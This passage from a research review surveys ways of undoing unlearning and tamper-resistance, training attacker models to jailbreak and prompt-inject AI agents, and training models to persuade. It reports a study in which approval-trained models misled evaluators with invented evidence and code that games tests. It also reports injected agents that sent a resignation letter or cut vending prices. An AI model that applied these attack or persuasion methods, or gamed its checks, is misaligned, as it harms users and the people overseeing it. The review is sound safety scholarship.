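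The leak matters most for privacy. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment, but reveals the link by refusing oddly. The leak matters less for hazardous knowledge, since anyone can guess which subjects a developer would remove. The benchmarks may overstate how well the attack works, because two of the three use questions built from fixed patterns, and a real forget set would be less regular.

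### Which method does the reversing?

Much of the unlearning in these studies uses preference training, but the relearning uses ordinary fine-tuning. There is little direct evidence that DPO or reinforcement learning would recover more. Fan and colleagues define relearning broadly enough to include a reversed forget loss, but they, Xu and colleagues, and Sepahvand and colleagues all describe their attacks as fine-tuning. None of the three groups compares these attacks with DPO or reinforcement learning under matched conditions.

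The mathematics gives some reasons to expect fine-tuning to work well. Reversing the NPO loss would produce a weak update where an attacker needs a strong one. In the earlier example, at $h = -50$, the weight is 0.013, compared with 1 for the fine-tuning loss. DPO could avoid this problem by training the model to prefer the forgotten answer over "I don't know", but the attacker would need the forgotten answer to build the pair, and could then fine-tune on it directly.

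Reinforcement learning doesn't need the forgotten text, but if unlearning has made the right answer so rare that every sample fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The advantage that Feng and colleagues found for reinforcement learning in unalignment may therefore not carry over to reversing unlearning. Reinforcement learning might still help an attacker who lacks the forgotten text and is working on an only partly unlearned model, but researchers would need to test that directly. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is already so effective that a better method would save little effort.

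### Tamper-resistant training and data filtering

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to try to make the safeguard survive them. O'Brien and colleagues cite two groups who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run. They reported that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often sooner.

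O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the knowledge from forming. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to WMDP-Bio. In the strictest version, they removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

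The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers reported that this was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The effect of filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

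The test stopped at 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A well-funded attacker could go much further. Filtered models could also use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The team also tried teaching the models false information in place of what had been removed, which often raised the models' benchmark scores.

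*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of unwanted material towards random values, with several filters, which removed either whole documents or individual tokens from the training data. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

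*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression. While a model learns from the filtered text, training periodically switches to some of the removed documents and applies gradient ascent to them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
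|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's lead over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little loss on general text. Gradient ascent works surprisingly well during pretraining, given how badly it damages finished models. Even so, the largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could erase its disadvantage on medical text with about 0.01% as much data. On medical questions, a longer attack brought DETER level with token filtering.

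These counts aren't comparable to the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answered benchmark questions after a fixed amount of training, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training its text prediction needed to catch up. By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, document filtering alone lasted only 100,000 tokens.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing information explains the resistance at all. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds, because the speed depends on how the outputs respond to a change in each weight. An attacker can therefore look for a version of a model that gives the same outputs but learns faster. Any guarantee based only on the information in the model has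 to hold for the fastest version too. They construct a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about the target task and learns it in a single step.

They tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, using 293 training updates and a change to the weights that takes little compute and leaves the outputs the same. The filtered model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 58.5% to 69.3%, close to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On held-out questions, it rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. A change in the other direction slowed the unfiltered model's learning, so that it scored 42.7% on the held-out questions, below the unmodified filtered model, even though it had seen all the hazardous material.

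The change closed about 60% of the gap on held-out scores, which are a better guide than training scores because a model can raise its training score by memorising. These averages come from three runs that differed by several points, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so filtering may still slow a longer one. But a developer who wants to rely on filtering for resistance would have to test it against attackers who alter the weights before training.

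## Training models to attack other models

Unalignment and relearning require a model's weights or a service that will fine-tune it. An adversary who has neither can train a second model, called an attacker model, to write inputs that make the target model fail. This training needs only the target's responses, so it works on commercial models that return nothing but text. AI companies also train attacker models to find weaknesses before others do, which they call automated red-teaming.

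Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the target to answer a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a page, file or message that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. Someone who only asked for a summary of their email could lose money or private files this way.

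### The training loop

Training starts with a goal, such as getting an email agent to forward a private document. The attacker model writes an input, the target responds, and a judge scores how far the response achieved the goal. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring inputs more likely. In symbols, training looks for the attacker $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{g,\; p\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g)}\big[r(M(p),\, g)\big],$$

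where $g$ is the goal, $p$ is the input the attacker writes, $M(p)$ is the target's response and $r$ is the judge's score. Apart from the KL penalty, which some versions keep, this is the RLHF objective with a second model placed between the answer and the judge.

Safety-trained models may refuse to attack other models. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, therefore started with a model that had no safety training. But Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tried seven unaligned models, three of them made with GRP-Obliteration, and concluded that such models aren't automatically good attackers, so they had to train specifically for the task.

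The attacker's reward also can't just be the defender's reward with the sign flipped. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, using the same kind of pairwise comparisons as DPO. They point out that if the judge prefers whatever is worst for the defender, the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither safe nor useful. They therefore gave the two models objectives that conflict but aren't exact opposites. Negating an assistant's reward fails for much the same reason.

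### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. With a judge that only records success or failure, the probability of a mixed group is

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K,$$

where $s$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $K$ is the number of attempts in the group. The second term is the chance that all of them fail, and the third is the chance that all succeed.

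| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger groups help, but they take more queries. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need about 690 attempts per task for an even chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures. If it never succeeds, no number of attempts will produce one. Mixed groups are as rare at a 99% success rate as at 1%, so the attacker learns equally little at either rate. Average success rates can also mislead. If attacks always succeed on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, the average is 10%, but no group is mixed.

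Graded scores ease the problem for jailbreaks, as they do in GRP-Obliteration. The outcome of a prompt injection is closer to binary, since the agent either carries out the planted instruction or ignores it.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that ordinary GRPO stalls against well-defended models even when a few attacks succeed. The attacker starts repeating the wording of those few and stops trying alternatives, and the many failures dilute the training signal from the successes. *PISmith* modifies GRPO to counter both effects. On one benchmark, its attacks on GPT-5-nano succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary GRPO. It also broke published defences against prompt injection, including one that Meta had built with DPO, which, like GRPO, is a preference method.

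### From GPT-4 Turbo to the Atlas browser

Bullwinkel and colleagues trace the idea of training one language model to red-team another to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022. Early attackers of this type tended to repeat themselves, and Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI set out to fix that. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the jailbreak experiments, OpenAI's moderation tool judged whether an attack had worked, and the diversity score measured how much the attacks differed from one another:

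| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained only to succeed | 96% | 0.02 |
| Also rewarded for variety | 79% | 0.14 |

The 96% figure overstates how well the attacks worked. Each attack had a specific goal, such as getting advice on a particular crime, and the attacker trained only to succeed never achieved its goal. It had instead learned to provoke any answer that the moderation tool would flag. Even the best of the other versions met its goal only 15% of the time, which is a serious limitation for an adversary who wants something specific.

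For prompt injection, the judge checked only the assigned goal, so the attacker couldn't take this shortcut. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained ones succeeded 32% to 42% of the time. The goals were mostly harmless, such as making the target include a certain phrase or reply in a certain style.

By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the attacker could test a draft prompt injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions in response, and then revise the draft. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, and calls the attacker's access to it an "asymmetric advantage".

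The attacker found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated model to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much safer the agent became.

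### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, trained from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that the training used roughly as much compute as reinforcement learning on the company's recent production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could stay safe by doing nothing. Self-play also helps maintain the training signal, because the defenders improve as the attacker starts to win too often, which keeps the results mixed.

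In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, but with many defenders it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. Relatedly, *Active Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining the target at intervals pushes an attacker toward harder and more varied attacks. However, when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in alternation with GRPO, the attacks still became repetitive, and two recent remedies didn't help.

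Wallace and colleagues limited what GPT-Red could change. It usually controlled one tool response or a few unprivileged files, as a real outsider might, and an attack that broke the rules received no reward. They also rejected jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a translation or similar change, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. Attackers in their experiments still often found ambiguous instructions where the checking program recorded a violation even though the target had acted reasonably.

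### How much better than people?

OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the GPT-Red model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, but not on these scenarios.

Only part of GPT-Red's lead over the human testers comes from its special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the testers when it had to submit a single untested attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that this result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never produces.

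OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is better evidence of practical danger than a benchmark score, although few outsiders would have such a close simulation of their target.

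### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the malicious text comes in the conversation itself and tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. How often GPT-5.6 still fails depends heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
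|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | 0% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks and types of task held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The first four rows come from OpenAI's two accounts and The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, which reports that the strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 model. The last row, from Wallace and colleagues, covers several tests and overlaps with the fourth. It is the best guide to how the model would handle something unfamiliar, and the improvement it shows is far from complete. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score on some of these tests.

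Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because the models differ in many other ways and earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped to train several of them. Wallace and colleagues got clearer evidence from a smaller controlled experiment, in which they trained the same type of defender against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

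GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks that unfold over several messages, so a defender trained on its attacks may be weakest against these. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), human testers will keep covering image and multi-message attacks.

### Small attackers from a university

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and Chris Choquette-Choo, who helped create it, told reporters that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". Two months later, researchers at Pennsylvania State and Purdue universities reported that they had successfully attacked the GPT-5.6 family with a 4-billion-parameter model.

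In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed that PISmith and another leading method never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra. The untrained attacker failed on every attempt, so it had no successes to learn from. They solved this problem and tested their solution on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt-injection cases involving shopping, software projects and daily tasks.

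| Target | Success on one try | Success within ten tries | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% | 0% |

If every case on Terra had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 18.3% per try would have produced at least one success in ten tries in about 87% of cases. This happened in only 45% of cases, so Terra's weaknesses must be concentrated in certain cases.

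The same attacker also succeeded against six models it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten tries ranged from 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on a DeepSeek model, and was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna. On a model with a recent defence designed to resist adaptive attackers, its success rate was 87.1%. On a second benchmark with different tasks, it succeeded against Terra in 29.9% of cases.

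These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI's most detailed claims are about GPT-5.6 Sol, which the universities didn't test, and its evaluations let the models reason at greater length. But the results show that high robustness against one attacker, even a very strong one, doesn't guarantee that related models will be robust against another. They also make it harder to argue that only a company with OpenAI's computing budget could build an effective attacker.

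Attackers can also be built without reinforcement learning. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Against Agent* that attackers trained with reinforcement learning often do badly against new targets. Their system collects attack strategies in a library, which it can apply to a new target without further training. With about ten queries per case, it succeeded 53.3% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the AgentDojo benchmark. The later transfer results in *Climbing the Hill* weaken the general criticism of trained attackers, but the two papers used different targets, so their results don't show which approach is stronger.

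### Who gains from a better attacker?

A successful attack is useful both to someone who wants to exploit the target and to a developer who wants data to train a more robust model. Developers such as OpenAI have some advantages over outside attackers, because they can see their models' private reasoning, run as many queries as they can afford and retrain the target on whatever they find. An outsider attacking a hosted model usually gets only its visible output, pays for every query and risks having the account closed.

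A model's developer has a harder job than an outsider attacking it, because the developer needs to find and fix many different weaknesses, while the outsider may need only one that works. An attacker model that repeats a single trick is therefore a poor source of training data for the developer, but it could still be useful to the outsider, at least until the developer notices the trick.

Robust targets also make attackers more expensive to train, because an attacker that always fails learns nothing. This barrier can be effective, as earlier methods' scores of zero against GPT-5.6 show, but *Climbing the Hill* demonstrates that it can be overcome. The barrier also doesn't protect against someone who obtains an already trained attacker, which is one reason the security of a model like GPT-Red matters. Meta and the university teams have published code for their methods, so both defenders and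 adversaries can build on them.

The balance depends most on whether the developer can update the target. A company can replace a hosted model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas. It can't recall copies of an open-weight model, and anyone who has a copy can practise attacks on it in private. Old versions are a problem too, since a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often when Wallace and colleagues replayed them on earlier GPT-5 models.

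Updating a model may leave much of its vulnerability in place. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and it succeeded within ten tries in 82.3% of cases. Meta reported that version 1.3 was more resistant to prompt injection, but the same attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases without further training.

The university tests ran in simulated environments, and OpenAI's tests in the competition scenarios left out the safeguards around a deployed model. Filters, monitoring and a requirement that the user confirm payments could stop many attacks that fool the model itself. OpenAI relies on such measures as well as training. When it updated Atlas, it said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

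## Training models to persuade

The attacker models in the previous section learned from how another model responded. The same kind of training works with a person as the target, if someone can measure how much the person's opinion changes. This produces a model that changes what people believe, whether or not the change is good for them.

### From approval to belief change

To train for persuasion instead of approval, the trainer asks a person how strongly they agree with a statement, lets them talk to the model, and asks again. The reward is the difference between the two ratings:

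$$r = s\,(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}),$$

where $b$ is the person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and $s$ is +1 if the trainer wants agreement to rise and −1 if the trainer wants it to fall. The rest of the RLHF objective can stay as it was.

Suppose a reader's support for a new tax is 40. The reader rates a courteous, balanced reply 9 out of 10 but stays at 40. Another reply irritates the reader, who rates it 5 out of 10 but moves to 52. Approval training reinforces the first reply, and persuasion training reinforces the second. The persuasion reward also has no term for truth, so a false claim that moves the reader 12 points gets the same reward as a true one with the same effect.

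This reward is slow to collect because each measurement of belief change takes several minutes of a person's time, whereas a judge model can score thousands of answers in an hour. The reward is also noisy, because people change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Trainers therefore need many conversations or a faster substitute for human participants.

### A reward model trained on conversations

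The largest test of this idea is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with the model and could exchange up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

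The first experiment supplied training data for the other two. The team used 56,283 conversations to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted change. The persuading model's weights stayed the same, so this setup tests a persuasion reward model without reinforcement learning.

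For comparison, the team also used supervised fine-tuning to make two Llama models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effect of each method in percentage points. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third, which used 20 candidates per turn.

| Persuading model | No persuasion training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward-model selection | Both |
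|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

Across the two Llama models, reward-model selection added 2.32 points. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Selection added about 0.6 points to the commercial models on average over both experiments, and made no measurable difference to them in the second.

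Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies resembled each other. A calculation supports this. If the candidates' predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Halving the spread halves the gain from choosing the best one, and going from 12 candidates to 20 recovers only a small part of the loss.

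### What the 51% compares

According to the paper's abstract, training methods raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose persuasive effect rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, from 5.93 to 8.97. The same method raised the effect of the larger Llama model by 28% and the average effect of the commercial models by about 6%.

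Selecting among candidate replies made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But in their experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored every candidate reply, and it had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone working only with open-weight models would need another scoring model of similar quality, and the experiments did not test one.

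Other changes had effects of similar size. Prompting a model to focus on facts and evidence, which requires no training, added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The team estimates that ten times as much pretraining compute would add 1.59 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, despite widespread worry about political messages tailored to individuals.

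### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight persuasion strategies in their prompts and estimated that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Reward-model selection made the Llama models produce 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model probably also selected for the quality of the claims or how the replies presented them.

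The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. Reward-model selection lowered that share by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the commercial ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share by 4.9 percentage points without making the models measurably more persuasive.

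Prompting for facts reduced accuracy more than the persuasion reward did. With that prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. These experiments therefore show a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the persuasion reward caused only a small part of it.

Models don't seem to persuade people by making false claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its claims became somewhat less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, offers a possible explanation: a model that tries to include more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

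Combining every method can still have a large effect. The team used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personal information used in each. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%, which works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

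### One month later

In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A separate group of participants read a fixed 200-word message from the same model, without any conversation.

| What participants received | Effect immediately | Effect after a month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, first round | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
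| GPT-4o conversation, second round | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Fixed message from GPT-4o, first round | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but after a month its lead over the fixed message had almost disappeared. The figure for the fixed message is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so conversation could still have had a modest advantage.

This follow-up covered only ordinary GPT-4o, before the team built the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from selection lasts. If the extra 2.32 points faded at the same rate as the rest, a little under one point would remain after a month.

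### A contrary result with fixed texts

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reported nearly the opposite ranking of methods. Supervised training on persuasive text helped, and preference training added nothing measurable.

They randomly assigned 835 adults in the United States to one of five groups. Everyone read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. One group read neutral texts and another read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts from successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first version was trained on text from conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. The second was also trained to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third then received preference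 training.

The preference method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. With $h$ as the log-ratio from the DPO loss, it minimises

$$\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, while IPO aims for a gap of exactly $1/(2\tau)$. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset that records readers' opinions before and after they read an argument. In each pair, the preferred argument was the one that had moved opinion further, so belief change supplied the labels here too.

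Dalmiere and colleagues report their results as $d$, the difference between two groups' average opinion change divided by the standard deviation of that change. Supervised training on persuasive arguments improved on the conspiracy-trained model by $d = 0.30$. Preference training then added $d = 0.03$, which is indistinguishable from zero.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
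|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A conversation | Fixed texts |
| Use of preferences | A reward model chose each reply during the conversation | Stored pairs changed the model's weights beforehand |
| Source of preference data | The experiment that also supplied the supervised examples | The dataset that also supplied the supervised examples |
| Model before persuasion training | A chat model | A model trained on conspiracy websites |
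| Gain from supervised training | 0.26 points, not significant | $d = 0.30$ |
| Gain from preferences | 2.32 points | $d = 0.03$, not significant |

Live selection has an advantage over stored pairs because the reward model can choose a reply that addresses what the person has just said. A model can learn from stored pairs only what tends to persuade readers in general, and a fixed text can't respond to an objection.

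Dalmiere and colleagues also suspect that their supervised training had already used up most of what could be learned from the dataset. This may be part of the explanation, but Hackenburg and colleagues also drew both kinds of training data from a single experiment, and selection still added more than 2 points to Llama models that had already had supervised training. However, their reward model learned from about six times as many conversations as their supervised training used, which may have made the overlap less of a problem.

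The difference in starting models probably explains why supervised training helped in only one of the studies. Examples of good arguments can greatly improve a model that has learned to write like a conspiracy website, whereas a chat model can already argue when asked.

The null result is also compatible with a sizeable effect. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of preference training runs from a loss of about 40% to a gain of nearly 50%, relative to how far the supervised model moved readers beyond the neutral text. Selection improved the Llama models by about a third in the *Science* experiments, which is well inside that range. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

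The French team also found that GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than the neutral texts did, which is harder to explain because GPT-4 had instructions to be persuasive and personal information about each reader. In the *Science* study, a short fixed message from GPT-4o moved people by 6 points. The French team did not preregister its study, and its data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. The *Science* study was preregistered and far larger, so it deserves more weight on whether a persuasion reward can work. It provides little evidence about whether DPO-style training on stored pairs can work.

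### Practising on model audiences

A trainer can use a language model as the audience instead of paying human participants. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was the change in the larger model's stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

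The framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational audience by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose an audience thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working and will support it if that estimate reaches 50%. An advocate commissions a trial that always gives a favourable result if the policy works, and gives one three times in seven if it doesn't. The audience knows how the trial is designed. Favourable results occur 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and the policy works in half of those cases, so a favourable result raises the audience's estimate to 50%. The audience therefore supports the policy 60% of the time, although the policy has only a 30% chance of working and the advocate has told no lies.

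In three-round conversations, the untrained model moved its audience by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. Training with either GRPO or PPO raised this to 0.38, but the trained model had almost no effect with a single message. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved its audience by 1.27 points over three rounds without persuasion training, so even after reinforcement learning the small model was much less persuasive than a more capable one.

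The improvement carried over to audiences the model hadn't trained against, but the choice of audience mattered more than the training. The untrained persuader moved a Mistral audience by 1.34 points, over six times as far as it moved the Llama audience. The audiences differ so much that it is hard to say which, if any, resembles a person.

Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge whether the model audience's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable, but the trained model didn't try to persuade any of these people. The paper also cites earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments. A persuader could therefore learn what sways a language model and be no better at persuading people. These results show that reinforcement learning can optimise a persuasion reward, as the theory already predicted, but not whether a model trained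 this way would persuade people.

### Misleading answers learned from approval

A model might also learn to mislead people when its developer only wants answers that people approve of. Someone checking an answer in a few minutes can't catch every error, so training on their approval rewards answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the passage questions, the reward came from a model of human judgments. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

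Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became barely more correct. With a reward model specific to the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points, from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the passages or invented it, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to try.

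Wen and colleagues' results would be strong evidence that ordinary training can accidentally produce a misleading model, but other researchers dispute them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they concede that their evidence is "not comprehensive". Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of what standard RLHF does, although one failed replication doesn't show that the effect is absent.

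The weaker claim, that approval and quality can come apart, has better support, such as the copied summaries that OpenAI's labellers preferred in 2019.

The *Science* study also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. This gain in persuasion was larger than the one the researchers got from their own reward model on the Llama models. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. OpenAI has not published enough about that training for outsiders to say whether human approval caused the change.

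### From paid participants to real campaigns

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their findings. The long, fact-heavy conversations that changed opinions most may also be the ones people are least willing to have in their own time.

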